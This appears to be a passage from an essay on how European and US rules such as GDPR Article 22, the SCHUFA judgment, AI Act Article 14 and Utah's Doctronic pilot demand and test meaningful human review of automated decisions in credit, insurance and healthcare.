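In European data protection law, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply where a contract, a law or explicit consent permits the decision. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result. The exceptions are narrower for health data.

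Guidance from European data protection authorities requires meaningful involvement from someone with the authority and competence to change the result. This closes a loophole that the word "solely" seems to create, in which a company adds a person who signs everything. An insurer in Germany that used a system like PxDx would therefore probably be making automated decisions, even if a doctor signed each one.

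In the SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered what happens before a person signs off on a decision. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and she asked SCHUFA to explain the score and delete information she thought was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how such scores work, but would not reveal the weights it used. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

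The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, the woman would have been left without an explanation from either company. The bank that made the decision couldn't explain the score, and SCHUFA, which could, maintained that it had decided nothing.

By the same reasoning, a vendor whose software predicts when a patient should leave a nursing home could be making the decision, if the insurer relies strongly on the prediction. But the Court didn't say how much reliance is too much. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. A panel can usually agree with an AI without relying on it strongly, and having the panel judge each case before it sees the AI's suggestion would help to show whether it does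 rely on it.

A 2025 judgment by the Court of Justice made the right to an explanation more useful. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data, and that a formula she couldn't understand would not be enough. Cigna's answer to van Terheyden's appeal similarly gave him a reason specific enough to challenge.

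### Article 14 and the overseer's attention

The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. Among other things, the provider must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need.

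These duties require more than a signature, but knowing about automation bias doesn't prevent it. A radiologist may know that she tends to follow a computer's suggestions and still be unable to tell which ones are wrong. Article 14 also doesn't require her to approve each result before it takes effect. In Baum and Laux's terms, a switch may be enough, so a system can sometimes act unless someone intervenes. The rule is stricter for identifying people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

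The Act doesn't cover every decision insurers make either. Its high-risk list includes software that sets prices or assesses risks for life and health insurance, but doesn't clearly include software that private insurers use to decide claims. Nowak points out that another entry, on essential public assistance, applies only to public authorities and those acting on their behalf. Software that counts as a medical device may be high-risk under separate provisions, which could matter to a tumour board.

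European organisations also have more time to prepare. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the high-risk list and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. Companies can use the delay to test their overseers, though it doesn't oblige them to. Before the duties begin, an insurer that wants to meet Ben Green's demand for evidence that oversight works could measure how many planted errors its doctors catch.

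### Utah's automated prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot with Doctronic, a company that offers medical consultations by AI, to let its system renew some prescriptions without a doctor's approval. A patient with a long-term condition answers questions about her health and an existing prescription. The system can renew the prescription if it finds no problem, and it refers uncertain cases to a doctor. The pilot excludes controlled drugs such as opioids, and doctors review the early renewals in each class of medicine before the system acts alone.

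The case for the pilot is that waiting can also harm patients. Someone who runs out of blood pressure tablets on a Friday may go without them until she can reach a doctor, and a doctor who renews hundreds of prescriptions may check each one only briefly. The state gave Doctronic relief from rules that normally require a professional to act, in return for supervision and reporting. Doctronic says its malpractice insurance covers the AI, so an injured patient may have someone to claim from.

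Like the insurance laws, the pilot allows software to approve requests but leaves refusals to a person. A wrong approval is more dangerous in the pilot, however. For example, a patient whose kidneys have begun to fail might need a lower dose, and an automatic renewal could delay the appointment at which a doctor would have noticed.

Doctronic has reported that its AI agrees closely with doctors in urgent-care cases, but renewing a prescription is a different task. Early checks of renewals by doctors are better evidence, though they can miss rare harms. If doctors checked 300 renewals and found no serious mistakes, the true rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, or 1,000 serious mistakes in 100,000 renewals. A fair test would compare patients who use the service with similar patients who renew through a doctor, and count missed doses and hospital admissions as well as wrong renewals.

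### Proving that somebody decided

The rules differ in what they demand of a person, and none of them requires her to spend a minimum time on a case.

| Rule | Must a person act? | Competence | Reasons | What could reveal a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1120 | Yes, for refusals on medical grounds | Licensed and competent in the clinical issues | Written clinical reasons for a refusal | Records showing that the reviewer never opened the file |
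| WISeR | Yes, for refusals | Licensed clinician | Explanation for a refusal | Independent clinicians approving many refused requests |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Usually, for significant decisions, with exceptions | Authority and competence to change the result, under official guidance | Useful information about how the system reached its result | Reviewers almost never departing from a score, even when given reason to |
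| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Someone must be able to oversee and intervene | Training, competence and authority | An explanation for some decisions, under a separate article | Overseers who can't reverse a result or don't notice planted errors |
| Utah's pilot | Not for each routine renewal | Doctors handle early checks and referrals | No separate reasons from a doctor for each renewal | Independent doctors finding unsafe renewals |

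A licence and a signature are easy to check. If a rule requires only these, a court can tell who is responsible for a decision but not whether that person thought about it. The same is true of a law that reserves a director's seat for a human being. Checking whether someone thought about a decision requires records of the work. Cigna's own monthly scorecards counted the cases each doctor handled, and reporters used them to show that doctors had only seconds for each case.

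It also matters who has to produce the records. Under the GDPR, the organisation using personal data must be able to show that it follows the rules. The patients suing UnitedHealth had to go to court for much of their evidence, and Elkins's order came more than two years after they filed. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who rubber-stamped software's output would struggle to comply with state law, but it was responding to a reporter's description of PxDx.

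A regulator could require insurers to report how many refusals each doctor signs per hour, how often she opens the file and how often she approves a claim that the software marked for refusal. None of these figures would be conclusive. For example, a doctor could leave a file open while she did something else. The regulator could then have independent doctors reassess a random sample of the refusals, including those that nobody appealed.
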